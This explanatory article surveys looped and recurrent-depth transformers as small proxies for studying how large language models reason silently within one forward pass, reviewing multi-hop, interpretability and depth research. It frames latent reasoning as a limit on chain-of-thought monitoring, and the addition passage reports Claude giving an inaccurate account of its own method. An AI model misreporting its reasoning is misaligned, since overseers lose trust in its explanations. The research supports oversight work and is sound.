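# Looped and Recurrent-Depth Transformers as Small Stand-Ins for the Hidden Reasoning of Large Models

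## How transformers gain extra steps of computation

A looped transformer, or recurrent-depth transformer, is a language model that applies the same layers several times before it outputs a word. An ordinary transformer, the design behind most large language models, runs each layer once, and every layer has its own weights (the numbers that training adjusts). Looping therefore gives a small model more consecutive steps of computation without adding weights.

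Looped models also interest researchers who study latent reasoning, which is multi-step computation that a model carries out in its internal vectors without writing out the steps. Large ordinary models do some of this. It matters for oversight because people who monitor an AI system can read only the reasoning that it writes out. A small looped model might reason silently in the same way as a large ordinary one, or it might compute the same answers differently. To distinguish these cases, researchers need some understanding of how a transformer uses its layers.

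### Layers and dependent steps

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A transformer holds a vector of hundreds or thousands of numbers, called the hidden state, for each token position. In each layer, an attention step adds information from earlier positions to this vector, and a small feed-forward network then transforms the result at each position separately. After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a probability for every token in its vocabulary. One run from input to next-token prediction is called a forward pass. To write a sentence, the model makes one forward pass per token and appends each new token to its input.

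Each layer of a transformer does an enormous number of multiplications in parallel, but the layers run in order, so layer 7 can use layer 6's output but not layer 8's. The number of layers therefore limits how many steps a calculation can take when each step needs the result of the one before. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) measures this limit as the longest chain of elementary operations that a model can perform without passing through something a person can read, such as a written token. For Google's Gemma 3 models, the paper's upper bound rises from 4,490 operations at 1 billion parameters to 11,662 at 27 billion, an increase of only about 2.6-fold for 27 times as many parameters.

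A multi-hop question is one whose answer requires chaining two or more facts. For example, "Who is the teacher of the advisor of the instructor of Jennifer?" has three hops. Suppose the model has separately learned that Jennifer's instructor is Robert, Robert's advisor is Maria, and Maria's teacher is Paul. It cannot look up Robert's advisor until it has identified Robert, so the natural solution is to find Robert in an early layer, Maria in a later one, and Paul in a still later one.

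Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found this order in a small GPT-2-style transformer that they trained from scratch on invented facts about 500 people. The model answered four-hop questions of this form. The researchers replaced its hidden state at one layer with the hidden state from another question, chosen so that only one person in the chain differed. Changing the first person had the strongest effect in layer 1 and little effect in deeper layers. Changing the second had an effect mainly in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people had an effect in deeper layers.

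These small models use roughly one layer per hop, but this is not a general law. Yao and colleagues prove that k hops require at least k/(8pdH) layers, where p is the numerical precision in bits, d the width of the hidden state and H the number of attention heads. For the smallest GPT-2 with 32-bit numbers, the denominator is about 2.4 million, so the bound places no real constraint on a three-hop question. Merrill and Sabharwal (2025), in *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way*, prove that some long chains need far fewer layers than links. To decide whether two points in a network of n points are connected, a transformer needs a depth proportional only to the logarithm of n, because it can combine links in pairs, then pairs of pairs. They calculate that 32 layers are enough for 128 points and 80 layers for about 2 billion. This shortcut is hard to apply to Jennifer's question, because the model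 would have to work out "the teacher of the advisor" for every possible person before the name Robert was available.

The number of layers limits how many dependent steps a transformer can compute, but a large trained model may use far fewer. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) reviews earlier measurements in which the second half of the layers contributed much less to the hidden state than the first half. Those measurements also gave no evidence that the later layers combined partial results on multi-hop questions.

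### Three ways to add steps

The direct way to give a transformer more steps of computation is to add layers. Each new layer has its own weights, which take up memory and need training.

A transformer can also gain steps by running existing layers again. *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of developers replacing a 120-layer model with one that makes two passes through 60 layers, which keeps the depth about the same but halves the number of separate layers.

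The remaining option is to feed something back to the input. In a chain of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer, the model feeds back each token it writes. Once it has written "Robert", the next forward pass starts with that name at layer 1 and can use every layer for the next lookup. A model can also feed back a continuous thought, a hidden state that takes the place of the token, as in the training method Coconut. If a model produces ten continuous thoughts in a row, the longest unreadable chain of computation is about ten times as long as in one forward pass.

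A model that reasons in writing also carries forward information that is not in the words. As it writes, it keeps an attention cache of the vectors that each layer computed at each earlier position, which the same layer reads at later positions. At the position after "Robert", the model can therefore use both that word and much of what it computed while producing it. But the cache cannot carry results down to earlier layers. A vector that layer 20 stored can influence layer 20 and the layers above it, but never layer 1. In the analysis by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, unreadable information in an ordinary transformer moves only up through the layers or forward along the text, and the written token is the only route from late layers back to early ones. That token carries little information, at most 16 bits for a vocabulary of 65,536, whereas a continuous thought consists of thousands of numbers.

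Loops add steps in a different place from either kind of feedback. *Retrofitting Recurrent Depth into a Pretrained Language Model* (2026) describes how to add loops to an existing model. In the resulting model, the sequence stays the same length however many loops run. Attention operates across token positions within each loop, and only the hidden state passes from one loop to the next. The machine-learning writer Raschka notes that reusing layers does not in itself suppress a written chain of thought, although a model that computes more before each token may need to write fewer tokens.

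### The looped design

Most of the looped language models in current research have three parts. A prelude of ordinary layers turns the input into vectors, a recurrent block of layers runs several times, and a coda of ordinary layers turns the result into a prediction. In the notation of Geiping, McLeish and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning*, with input x, prelude P, recurrent block R, coda C and r loops:

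e = P(x)

sᵢ = R(e, sᵢ₋₁) for i = 1, …, r

p = C(sᵣ)

Here e is the output of the prelude, sᵢ is the hidden state after loop i, and p is the set of probabilities for the next token. In Geiping and colleagues' design, the starting state s₀ is random noise. The block receives e again in every loop, which they explain by analogy to gradient descent, a procedure that improves a guess through repeated small corrections. Each correction must use the data as well as the current guess, or the result would depend only on the starting point. With e present in every loop, the state can settle to the same value from different random starts. A state that further loops no longer change is called a fixed point.

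The effective depth of a model is the number of layers a token passes through in one forward pass, counting repeats. With a layers in the prelude, b in the looped block, c in the coda and r loops, it equals a + r × b + c. For example, a model with 2 prelude layers, 4 looped layers, 2 coda layers and 6 loops has 2 + 4 + 2 = 8 layers of weights and an effective depth of 2 + 6 × 4 + 2 = 28. The 3.5-billion-parameter model Huginn has the same 2-4-2 shape, with more loops. *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?* (Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis, 2026) counts 12d² parameters in a layer of width d. At a width of 1,024, this gives the following sizes, excluding the token embeddings and the small matrix that joins e to the state.

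| Model | Layers of weights | Effective depth | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, 8 layers | 8 | 8 | 101 million |
| Looped, 2-4-2 with 6 loops | 8 | 28 | 101 million |
| Ordinary, 28 layers | 28 | 28 | 352 million |

The looped model stores fewer weights but does no less arithmetic, since it still performs 28 layers' worth of calculation for every token. Its attention cache can also grow with the number of loops.

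*Universal Transformers* (Dehghani, Gouws and colleagues, 2018) introduced the idea of a transformer that repeats a single block. Earlier recurrent networks processed a text one word at a time. The Universal Transformer instead updated all positions at once and repeated that update, adding a signal at each step to mark the step number. The design was meant to fix a weakness of ordinary transformers, which often failed at simple tasks such as copying when the input was longer than the training examples. Each position could also stop after a different number of steps, using adaptive computation time, a mechanism Graves introduced in 2016. On a set of simple reading tests, the model averaged 2.3 steps per position when the answer depended on one fact, 3.1 for two facts and 3.8 for three, with a wide spread around each average.

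The Universal Transformer with halting combined three properties that later discussions often treat as one. One is shared weights, meaning that the network uses the same parameters in more than one place. Sharing weights does not by itself make a loop, since many language models use one matrix both to turn input tokens into vectors and to score output tokens. Another is an iterated state, where the output of a computation becomes its next input. An ordinary transformer has something close to this, because each layer revises the hidden state from the layer below, but each layer uses different weights.

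The last of these properties is a variable number of loops. A model can share weights across all its layers, as the 2020 language model ALBERT did, and still run at a fixed depth. *Universal Transformers Need Memory* (2026) notes that later versions of the Universal Transformer often dropped the halting mechanism and kept only the shared weights. Deep equilibrium models, which *Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (2026) counts among the early relatives of looped models, solve directly for the fixed point and have no set number of layers. Geiping and colleagues vary the number of loops at random during training so that a user can choose it afterwards. Learning when to stop has proved harder. In *Thinking Deeper, Not Longer* (2026), a Universal Transformer with learned halting barely increased its steps on harder problems, and its accuracy fell to chance when it had to trace paths of eight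 or more links.

Large ordinary transformers also revise a hidden state many times, but they share no weights between layers and run the same number of layers on every input. If a looped model succeeds only because it can run longer on hard inputs, ordinary models have no direct equivalent of that success.

### Why researchers want a small proxy

A proxy is a small model that researchers study to learn about a larger one. The largest models are hard to study directly. Their developers often keep the weights and even the number of layers secret, so outsiders can test how well such a model answers without written reasoning but cannot examine the computation that produces its answers. Retraining a large model at several depths would settle many questions, but few laboratories could justify the cost.

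Small ordinary models are easy to inspect, but they do little latent reasoning. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) cites a 2021 result in which a model with 6 billion parameters solved 20.6 percent of a set of grade-school math problems with written steps, and 5.2 percent when trained to answer at once. Yao and colleagues taught a much smaller model to chain facts silently, but longer chains required far more examples. On their larger dataset, two-hop questions took about 20,000 training questions, three-hop questions ten times as many, and four-hop questions a hundred times as many. Presenting easier questions first cut the four-hop requirement to five times the two-hop figure.

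A looped model can be deep yet small enough for a university group to train. If it has learned to work at many depths, a researcher can add or remove loops without changing the weights and record the hidden state after each loop. Interest in these models has grown since press reports suggested that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra may use a looped design.

There is a theoretical reason to expect some resemblance between looped and ordinary transformers. Merrill and Sabharwal point out that a looped transformer with a fixed number of loops is a special case of an ordinary transformer of the same effective depth, one in which some layers have identical weights. An ordinary model of equal width and depth could therefore compute anything the looped model computes. The reverse does not hold, because an ordinary model can use different layers for different jobs, while a looped block must use the same weights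 at every step. And the fact that an ordinary model could follow the looped procedure is not evidence that it learns to do so in training.

### Three tests for a proxy

A looped model's value as a proxy depends on how well it matches the large model in behaviour, mechanism and response to depth, and it can match in one of these respects but not another.

The behavioural test is whether the two kinds of model get the same problems right when neither may write out its reasoning. In *Reasoning with Latent Thoughts*, Saunshi, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) trained small networks on symbolic versions of grade-school arithmetic problems. An ordinary eight-layer network and a single layer looped eight times both scored 73.2 percent. That is encouraging, but the two networks may have missed different problems. The share of problems that both missed would be 26.8 percent if their errors coincided completely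 and about 7 percent if their errors were unrelated. A share near the higher figure would pass the test, and one near the lower figure would fail it. A looped model can also fail by having different strengths from the ordinary model. In general language modelling, Saunshi and colleagues found that looped models came close to equally deep ordinary models on reasoning tasks but were worse at recalling memorised facts.

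The mechanistic test is whether the two models take the same internal steps. Researchers check this by training probes (simple classifiers that read a particular item off the hidden state) and by swapping hidden states, as Yao and colleagues did. On the question about Jennifer, a looped model would pass if a probe found Robert after an early loop and Maria after a later one, and if swapping out Robert changed the answer as it does in the ordinary model. The swap is necessary because a hidden state can contain information that the model never uses. The looped model would fail if it reached Paul without first identifying Robert, perhaps because it had memorised the whole combination. The steps can occur at different depths in the two models, as long as they happen in the same order and serve the same functions.

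The test of response to depth is whether added loops act like added layers. Schwethelm and colleagues put a number on this for language modelling in general. They trained 116 models, all with an effective depth of 20 layers, that ran their recurrent block one, two, four or eight times, and fitted the prediction error L with the formula

L = E + A(N₁ + r^φ × N₂)^(−α) + B × D^(−β)

where N₁ is the number of parameters that the model uses once, N₂ the number in the recurrent block, r the number of loops and D the amount of training text. The other letters are constants fitted to the results. The exponent φ (phi) carries the answer. At φ = 1, a block looped r times is worth r separate blocks, which would be a clean pass. At φ = 0 the extra loops add nothing. The measured value was 0.46, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.41 to 0.53.

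If that value also held for the 2-4-2 model with 6 loops, its recurrent block would be as effective as an unlooped block about 2.3 times its size. The model would then predict text about as well as an ordinary 13-layer model, while doing as much computation as a 28-layer one. The exponent also depends on how the loop is built and trained. It fell to 0.38 when the researchers sent the training signal back through only the later loops, a common shortcut, and rose to 0.65 when they gave the state parallel channels between loops.

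This measurement covers text prediction in general, which often depends on stored knowledge, and added layers increase storage as well as the number of computation steps. On mathematical word problems, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models beyond run-to-run variation. A loop could therefore be worth half a layer for predicting an encyclopedia article and a whole layer for tracing a chain of facts. A looped model would pass a test on a reasoning task if adding loops raised its accuracy about as much as adding the same number of layers. It would fail if its score peaked after two loops and the next four added nothing, while an equally deep ordinary model kept improving.

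## What large ordinary models work out in one forward pass

To apply the three tests, researchers need to know what a large ordinary transformer does when it answers without written reasoning. Newer models can answer longer multi-hop questions this way than older models could, and in a few cases researchers have traced the intermediate steps inside the network. But researchers who compared easy and hard questions found no sign that models use more of their layers on the hard ones.

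### Two steps inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al., 2025) traces how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin". It could work this out in two steps, from Dallas to Texas and from Texas to Austin, or it could have memorised the answer from a similar sentence in its training text.

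A neuron in a language model usually responds to many unrelated things, so the researchers built a second, more readable model that imitates the first. It replaces the neurons in the feed-forward networks with 30 million features. Each feature is active on few inputs and often corresponds to a recognisable concept, such as Texas. For a given prompt, the researchers drew a graph of which features influenced which others. On the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to favour the word "Austin". The Dallas features also favoured "Austin" directly.

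The graph describes the imitation, so Lindsey and colleagues checked it by changing features in Claude itself. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then made the kind of swap that the mechanistic test requires, suppressing the Texas features and activating California features found with a matching prompt about Oakland. The model answered "Sacramento". If Claude had relied only on a memorised link between Dallas and Austin, changing the state would not have produced the capital of California.

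The experiment shows that a large ordinary model can chain two facts in one forward pass, but not how often it does so. The method gave the researchers a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they published the successes. The method also takes the model's attention patterns as given, so it cannot explain how the model selects which earlier positions to read.

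### Planning ahead and working in parallel

The same researchers gave Claude the first line of a rhyming couplet, "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and the model continued, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected it to choose the rhyme when it reached the last word.

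These features shaped the rest of the line. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model changed the middle of the line to suit "habit". When they activated a feature for "green" there, the model became more likely to end on "green", but activating it at other positions had no effect. In a random sample of 25 poems, the model ended the line on the injected word 70 percent of the time. The researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of the poems they examined, either because the method missed some or because the model does not always plan.

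This planning spans several forward passes. The model selects candidate words while it processes the line break, and later passes read the result from the attention cache. Researchers who examine a looped model only at the position where it gives its answer would miss this kind of computation.

Claude's method of addition poses a different problem for a proxy. When Claude adds 36 and 59, one group of features estimates that the sum is near 92, while another works out from the 6 and the 9 that it must end in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95. When asked how it found the answer, Claude described adding the ones and carrying the 1, but the researchers did not see it use that method. Because the two groups of features work in parallel, the calculation needs fewer consecutive layers than the written explanation has steps. A looped model that handled one digit per loop would give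 the same answers as Claude but fail the mechanistic test.

Claude can also use the result of a sum in a further calculation. When the model is given (4 + 5) × 3, its features for "4 + 5" would by default lead to the answer 9, but other features indicate that a multiplication remains. The model then uses 9 as an intermediate value and answers 27.

### How much newer models can do without writing

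Tracing individual answers shows little about how far silent reasoning extends, so researchers also score models on questions they must answer immediately. Memorisation makes these scores hard to interpret. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues give the example of asking which country hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. "Scarlett Johansson" and "United States" may have appeared together so often in training that a model can answer without working out the year. The researchers therefore excluded questions whose starting item and answer might have appeared together in training.

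Greenblatt (2026), in *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning*, reduced the same risk by joining facts that people rarely mention together. One of his three-hop questions asks for the motto of the US state that was Nth to join the union, where N is the atomic number of selenium. Selenium is element 34, Kansas was the 34th state, and its motto is "Ad astra per aspera". He designed the questions so that always guessing the most common answer would score below 5 percent. To check the facts themselves, he gave Claude Opus 4.5 each step separately, and it got 99.7 percent right. With written reasoning, it answered 96.8 percent of the full questions correctly.

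| Model | Two-hop questions correct | Three-hop questions correct |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (2023) | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 (2025) | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (2025) | 60% | 34% |

The scores for Opus 4 and Gemini 3 Pro come from prompts with filler tokens, a meaningless count from 1 to 300 after the question. Without the filler, Opus 4 scored 17 and 5 percent, and Gemini 3 Pro scored 46 and 18 percent. Scores did not rise with every release, since Opus 4 did better than the later Opus 4.5.

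The Gemini result is somewhat less certain because users cannot switch off that model's written reasoning. Greenblatt instead supplied the opening of its answer and counted any response that included reasoning as wrong. He estimated a little under a 10 percent chance that unseen reasoning had greatly inflated the scores.

Every model he tested scored at or near chance on four-hop questions. Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy had fallen from 60 percent on two-hop questions to 34 percent on three-hop questions. Another drop of the same proportion would still have left it at about 19 percent on four-hop questions.

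Another of Greenblatt's experiments suggests that a shortage of layers doesn't explain this drop. He put tables of the relevant facts in the prompt, so that Opus 4.5 could match text instead of recalling anything. When he repeated the question and the tables, the model correctly answered every two-hop and three-hop question and more than 75 percent of the four-hop ones. Opus 4.5 therefore has enough layers for four dependent lookups, at least when each lookup is easy. Recalling facts from the weights appears to be the harder part.

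Models were also better at recalling several facts in parallel and adding them than at chaining the same number of facts. In 2023 the researcher Leo Gao asked whether language models would be able, by 2026, to add uranium's atomic number to Euler's age at death without written reasoning. Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro each gave the right answer, 168, in all 128 attempts. Gao's harder question was which element has an atomic number equal to the number of faces on a cube plus Euler's age at death. A model must compute the sum, 82, before it can recall that the element is lead. Gemini 3 Pro succeeded in about 80 percent of attempts with filler tokens and 20 percent without them, while Opus 4 and Opus 4.5 failed every time.

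Researchers also express no-CoT ability as a time horizon, which is how long a person would need for tasks that the model completes with 50% success without written reasoning. In December 2025 Greenblatt estimated a horizon of about 3.5 minutes for Opus 4.5 on mathematics problems, and found that the horizon had been doubling roughly every nine months. The human times were a language model's estimates. According to *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026), models that are better at predicting text reliably do more without written reasoning. It adds that OpenAI has published this relationship for its own models, and that changes in architecture can add to the effect.

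### Where silent chaining fails

Storing facts in the weights could make chaining them harder because each fact is available only in certain layers. Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) investigated this in *Hopping Too Late*, using six open models with about 7 to 70 billion parameters and queries such as "The spouse of the performer of Imagine is". To find out whom a hidden state represented, they copied it into a second prompt that led the model to name and describe the person.

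The performer, John Lennon, appeared in the early layers at the word "Imagine", and the answer, Yoko Ono, appeared later, at the last word of the query. Across the questions that Llama 3 70B answered correctly, the intermediate name first appeared on average at layer 27 of 80 and the answer at layer 31. Yao and colleagues found the same order in their much smaller model.

The order creates a problem when a model stores the second fact too early. Suppose it identifies Lennon at layer 20 but can look up his wife only at layer 10. By then, layer 10 has already run. Biran and colleagues tested this explanation on questions that models got wrong although they had stored both facts. They copied the hidden state from a later layer into an earlier one, so that the model ran some of its layers again. This corrected 32 to 66 percent of the failures, depending on the model and on which position they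 changed.

The researchers counted a question as fixed if any combination of layers worked, and a 32-layer model has 496 possible combinations, so those percentages may include some lucky successes. The timing evidence is mixed. In Llama 3 8B, the intermediate name appeared at layer 8.9 on average when the model was right and 11.9 when it was wrong, but in two of the six models it appeared slightly earlier on the failures. Still, a looped model does run layers a second time, and researchers have tried loops as a remedy for two-hop failures.

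In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) found a more complete failure. They invented 693 chains of facts, such as "Russ is married to Hay" and "Hay was born in Showing", and taught them to four models, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 of the chains, the training data also included the two-hop question and its answer, so the models could learn the pattern. For the other 243, the models saw only the separate facts.

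The models learned the facts and usually answered the new two-hop questions when they could write out the steps. Without written steps, they scored no better than chance. The researchers could measure answer probabilities in only two of the models, and in both the correct answer was no more probable than a randomly chosen answer from the same test.

The order in which layers stored the facts does not fully explain the failure, because about half the chains should then have worked by luck. Balesni and colleagues also forced the correct order in Llama 3 8B by training the first fact of each chain into layers 0 to 12 and the second into layers 12 to 24, but the model still failed. They then trained its hidden state at layer 10 to represent the intermediate person, which worked on the training questions but not on new ones.

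They suggest that the model has to use the name in the middle of a chain in two ways. When it learns that Russ is married to Hay, it learns to produce "Hay" as an output. To find Hay's birthplace, it has to use "Hay" as an input, and a vector that works as an output may not work as an input. Writing the name out solves the problem because the model then reads it as an ordinary input.

This explanation does not account for all their results. The models had some success when both facts appeared in the same training document, although they could have learned a direct link from the first item to the last. Llama 3 8B also had some success when one fact was invented and the other came from its original training, as in "Who created Kevin's favorite programming language?" It averaged about 20 percent accuracy on such questions, even though it could recall about 65 percent of the real-world facts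 involved. It could not have learned a direct link for these questions, because the fictional person did not appear in the original training data. The researchers could not explain why one familiar fact helped so much.

### Do deeper models take more steps?

These limits leave open what a larger model does with its additional layers. Csordás, Manning and Potts (2025), in *Do Language Models Use Their Depth Efficiently?*, studied this mainly in Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. While the model processed grade-school math problems, they skipped one layer at a time at earlier positions in the text and measured how much the computation at later positions changed. Skipping a layer in the first half often had a large effect, but skipping one in the second half had almost none, except for a few layers near the top.

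The layers in the second half still affected the next word. When the researchers converted the hidden state at each layer directly into a prediction, the model's final top five candidates began to emerge around the middle of the network, and the later layers mainly adjusted their probabilities. This is consistent with Biran and colleagues' finding that in Llama 3 70B the answer to a two-hop query had usually appeared by layer 31. On this evidence, an 80-layer model may have only about 40 layers to chain facts.

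Csordás and colleagues then tested whether longer chains used deeper layers. They calculated a depth score,

d = Σ(l × eₗ) / Σeₗ

where l is the number of a layer and eₗ is its effect on later computation. The score rises when deeper layers have more influence. It did not rise with the number of hops in a set of multi-hop questions, or with the difficulty level in a set of mathematics problems. They used 20 questions at each level.

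They also compared a 28-layer Qwen 2.5 model (1.5 billion parameters) with a 48-layer one (14 billion). For every pair of layers, they fitted a linear formula to predict the large model's hidden state from the small one's. The best matches were between layers at the same relative depth, so the middle of one network corresponded to the middle of the other. If the large model had used its extra layers for new kinds of computation, the small model should have predicted those layers poorly. The researchers concluded that the large model performs much the same computation in more, smaller steps.

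In a follow-up, *What Affects the Effective Depth of Large Language Models?*, Hu, Zhou and Zhang (2025) studied Qwen 2.5 models with 1.5 to 32 billion parameters. They looked for the point at which layers stop mostly erasing information in the hidden state and start mostly reinforcing it. On grade-school math, this point came 61 percent of the way through the smallest base model, 43 percent through the 7-billion-parameter model and 73 percent through the largest. It did not come consistently later on harder tasks. Versions of the models that had learned to write long chains of thought did not use more of their layers, which suggests that their better reasoning came from writing out the steps.

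These studies do not rule out longer silent chains in larger models. In Hu and colleagues' comparison, the part of the network before the switch grew from about 17 layers to 47, so the largest model had more room for dependent steps even though that part's share of the network changed little. Measures that average over whole layers can also miss a small but decisive change, such as replacing Texas with California. The models in both studies are older than Gemini 3 Pro, and if they could rarely chain facts silently, an average over many questions would show little chaining.

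Csordás and colleagues found a different pattern in small transformers they trained from scratch on mathematics, which used more layers for later steps of a calculation. The effect was stronger in a model that shared weights between layers. A Llama model they fine-tuned on the same material mostly kept its old pattern. The transformer design therefore permits deeper computation on harder problems, but ordinary training on large amounts of text may not encourage it. This matters for proxy research because a small model trained on a single task may use its depth in a way that a large language model does not.

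Larger and newer models solve more without written reasoning, but there is only weak evidence that they do so through longer chains of dependent steps. They may instead recall facts more reliably or do more work in parallel. Opus 4's score on two-hop questions rose from 31 to 52 percent when Greenblatt used better-known facts, which suggests recall matters a great deal. If a model also recalls each fact at an earlier layer, it has more layers left for the next one. A looped model that improves by taking more steps could therefore reproduce the large models' gains in accuracy for a different reason.

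### What a faithful proxy would have to reproduce

The evidence from large ordinary models suggests several features to look for in a looped model:

- On some two-hop questions, the model forms the intermediate answer first, and replacing it changes the final answer to match.
- Shortcuts and parallel calculations operate alongside step-by-step chains.
- The model can choose a word in advance, store the choice at one position and use it at later ones.
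- Accuracy falls steeply with each added hop when the facts are in the weights, and much less when they are in the prompt.
- The model can know two facts separately and still fail to combine them without writing.
- Harder questions do not noticeably shift the computation into deeper layers.

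## Small looped transformers trained on a single task

A large language model's score on a multi-hop question depends on both how well it recalls facts and how many reasoning steps it can chain together. Researchers can remove the effect of recall by training a small network on one artificial task, with everything the answer depends on in the prompt. They can generate millions of such problems, and for some tasks they know the correct intermediate result at every step. On these artificial tasks, a pass through the loop can often replace a separate layer, but looped and ordinary networks do not always organise the computation in the same way.

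### Loops in place of layers

Saunshi and colleagues compared a block of k layers looped L times with two ordinary networks. One had kL separate layers, which gave it the same effective depth as the looped network but L times as many layer weights. The other had k layers, run once. The looped network should score about as well as the deep one if a task mainly requires depth, and little better than the shallow one if it mainly requires parameters.

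The networks had to answer at once on three tasks:

- **Addition.** The network adds up to 32 three-digit numbers, for example 315 + 120 + 045 + 824 = 1304. There are 10⁹⁶ possible lists of 32 such numbers, so memorising the answers is not an option.
- **p-hop induction.** The network reads 256 letters from a four-letter alphabet. Starting from the last letter, it finds the most recent earlier occurrence of that letter and moves to the letter just after it. That is one hop, and the network must make p of them.
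- **Synthetic maths.** The network reads a list of equations that define quantities in terms of one another and computes one of them, keeping only the remainder after division by 7.

| Task | Shallow network | Same layers, looped | Deep network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adding 32 numbers | 1 layer: 0.0% | 1 layer, 12 loops: 99.6% | 12 layers: 100% |
| Adding 32 numbers | 3 layers: 60.7% | 3 layers, 4 loops: 96.6% | 12 layers: 100% |
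| 32 hops | 1 layer: 49.0% | 1 layer, 6 loops: 99.5% | 6 layers: 99.6% |
| 32 hops | 2 layers: 59.4% | 2 layers, 3 loops: 99.8% | 6 layers: 99.6% |
| Synthetic maths | 1 layer: 24.5% | 1 layer, 8 loops: 73.2% | 8 layers: 73.2% |
| Synthetic maths | 2 layers: 54.0% | 2 layers, 4 loops: 73.6% | 8 layers: 73.2% |

Random guessing would score about 25 percent on the hop task and 14 percent on the maths task. The addition scores come from the best of three training runs, because the researchers were testing what each design could compute, not how reliably it would learn to do so.

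The maths task shows the effect of depth most clearly. One layer looped twice scored 52.3 percent, against 54.0 percent for an ordinary two-layer network. One layer looped four times scored 69.9 percent, against 71.3 percent for four ordinary layers, and at eight the two designs tied. A loop was therefore worth almost as much as a full layer, far more than Schwethelm and colleagues measured for general text prediction. But Saunshi and colleagues trained a separate network for each number of loops, so the result does not show that adding loops to an already trained network would bring the same gains.

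The behavioural test is less informative here. On the 32-hop problems, the scores of 99.5 and 99.6 percent mean that the looped and ordinary networks both answered correctly on at least 99.1 percent of the same problems. Any two methods this accurate would agree this closely, even if they worked very differently inside.

### Eight hops in three loops

A network with an effective depth of six cannot make 32 hops one after another if each layer does one lookup. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, introduced the hop task and showed how a transformer can solve it in far fewer layers than hops. A string with a larger alphabet makes the method easier to follow (the spaces are only for readability):

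HI GH FG EF DE CD BC AB A

The last letter is A. The most recent earlier A is in the pair AB, so the first hop lands on B. The most recent B before that point is in BC, so the second hop lands on C. The next five hops land on D, E, F, G and H, and the eighth lands on I.

A looped network could make one hop per loop. The hidden state at the final position would hold B after the first loop, C after the second and I after the eighth. Every loop would perform the same operation, finding the letter that follows the current one.

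The faster method uses the other positions too. The network first computes the one-hop destination of every letter in the string. Then, in each loop, every position copies the destination stored at its current destination, which doubles the length of its jump.

| Position | At the start (1 hop) | After loop 1 (2 hops) | After loop 2 (4 hops) | After loop 3 (8 hops) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final A | B | C | E | **I** |
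| B | C | D | F | trail ends |
| C | D | E | G | trail ends |
| E | F | G | I | trail ends |

In loop 1, the final A attends to B and copies C. In loop 2, it attends to C, which by now stores E. In loop 3, it attends to E, which by now stores I. The model has followed eight hops in three loops, and the final position never held D, F, G or H.

In Sanford and colleagues' construction, finding the one-hop destinations takes two more layers. The first copies to each position the letter before it, and the second finds the latest position where that copied letter matches the current one. The total for k hops is ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, or five for eight hops and seven for 32. When k is not a power of two, the network combines jumps of different lengths, such as 8, 2 and 1 for eleven hops. Saunshi and colleagues' trained networks managed 32 hops with an effective depth of six, one less than in this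 construction. The construction's depth is not a strict minimum, and a four-letter alphabet makes shortcuts possible.

Saunshi and colleagues proved that a single looped layer can carry out the same procedure in the same number of steps. Because the setup steps differ from the doubling steps, the layer contains the weights for all of them and uses a loop counter to select the right set. In principle, a looped layer built this way can imitate any ordinary transformer. But imitating 30 different layers requires roughly 30 layers' worth of weights, so looping saves parameters only when the computation repeats.

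### Why logarithmic depth matters

With doubling, a network can follow a thousand hops in about ten loops and a million in about twenty, so its number of layers is a poor guide to the longest chain it can follow. It does at least as many lookups as it would without doubling, but most of them happen in parallel.

Merrill and Sabharwal use the same doubling to decide whether two points in a network are connected. In each loop, their construction marks a pair (i, j) as connected if there is a known path from i to some midpoint k and another from k to j. The 32 layers needed for 128 points consist of 17 prelude layers, a two-layer block that runs seven times and one coda layer. The construction also needs n³ blank tokens as working space for n points, or more than two million when n is 128.

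These results matter because, under standard conjectures in complexity theory, no transformer of fixed depth can solve the connection problem for networks of every size. Merrill and Sabharwal show that extra width does not help unless it grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the input. Writing out a chain of thought does not help either if the number of written steps grows only logarithmically with input length. A looped transformer that adds a few loops each time the input doubles in length can solve the problem with one set of weights.

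Some tasks have no such shortcut. If another widely held conjecture is true, even logarithmic depth is not enough to evaluate an arbitrary logic circuit, where the output of each gate feeds into later ones. Doubling is also hard to apply when the links are facts stored in the weights, as in the question about Jennifer.

### Simulating a chain of thought

Loops can also carry out steps one at a time, as a written chain of thought does. Saunshi and colleagues prove that for any ordinary transformer that reasons by writing m tokens, some looped transformer produces the same output in m loops. The looped model's block has the layers of the original plus a small constant number of extra ones, and its prompt ends with m blank tokens.

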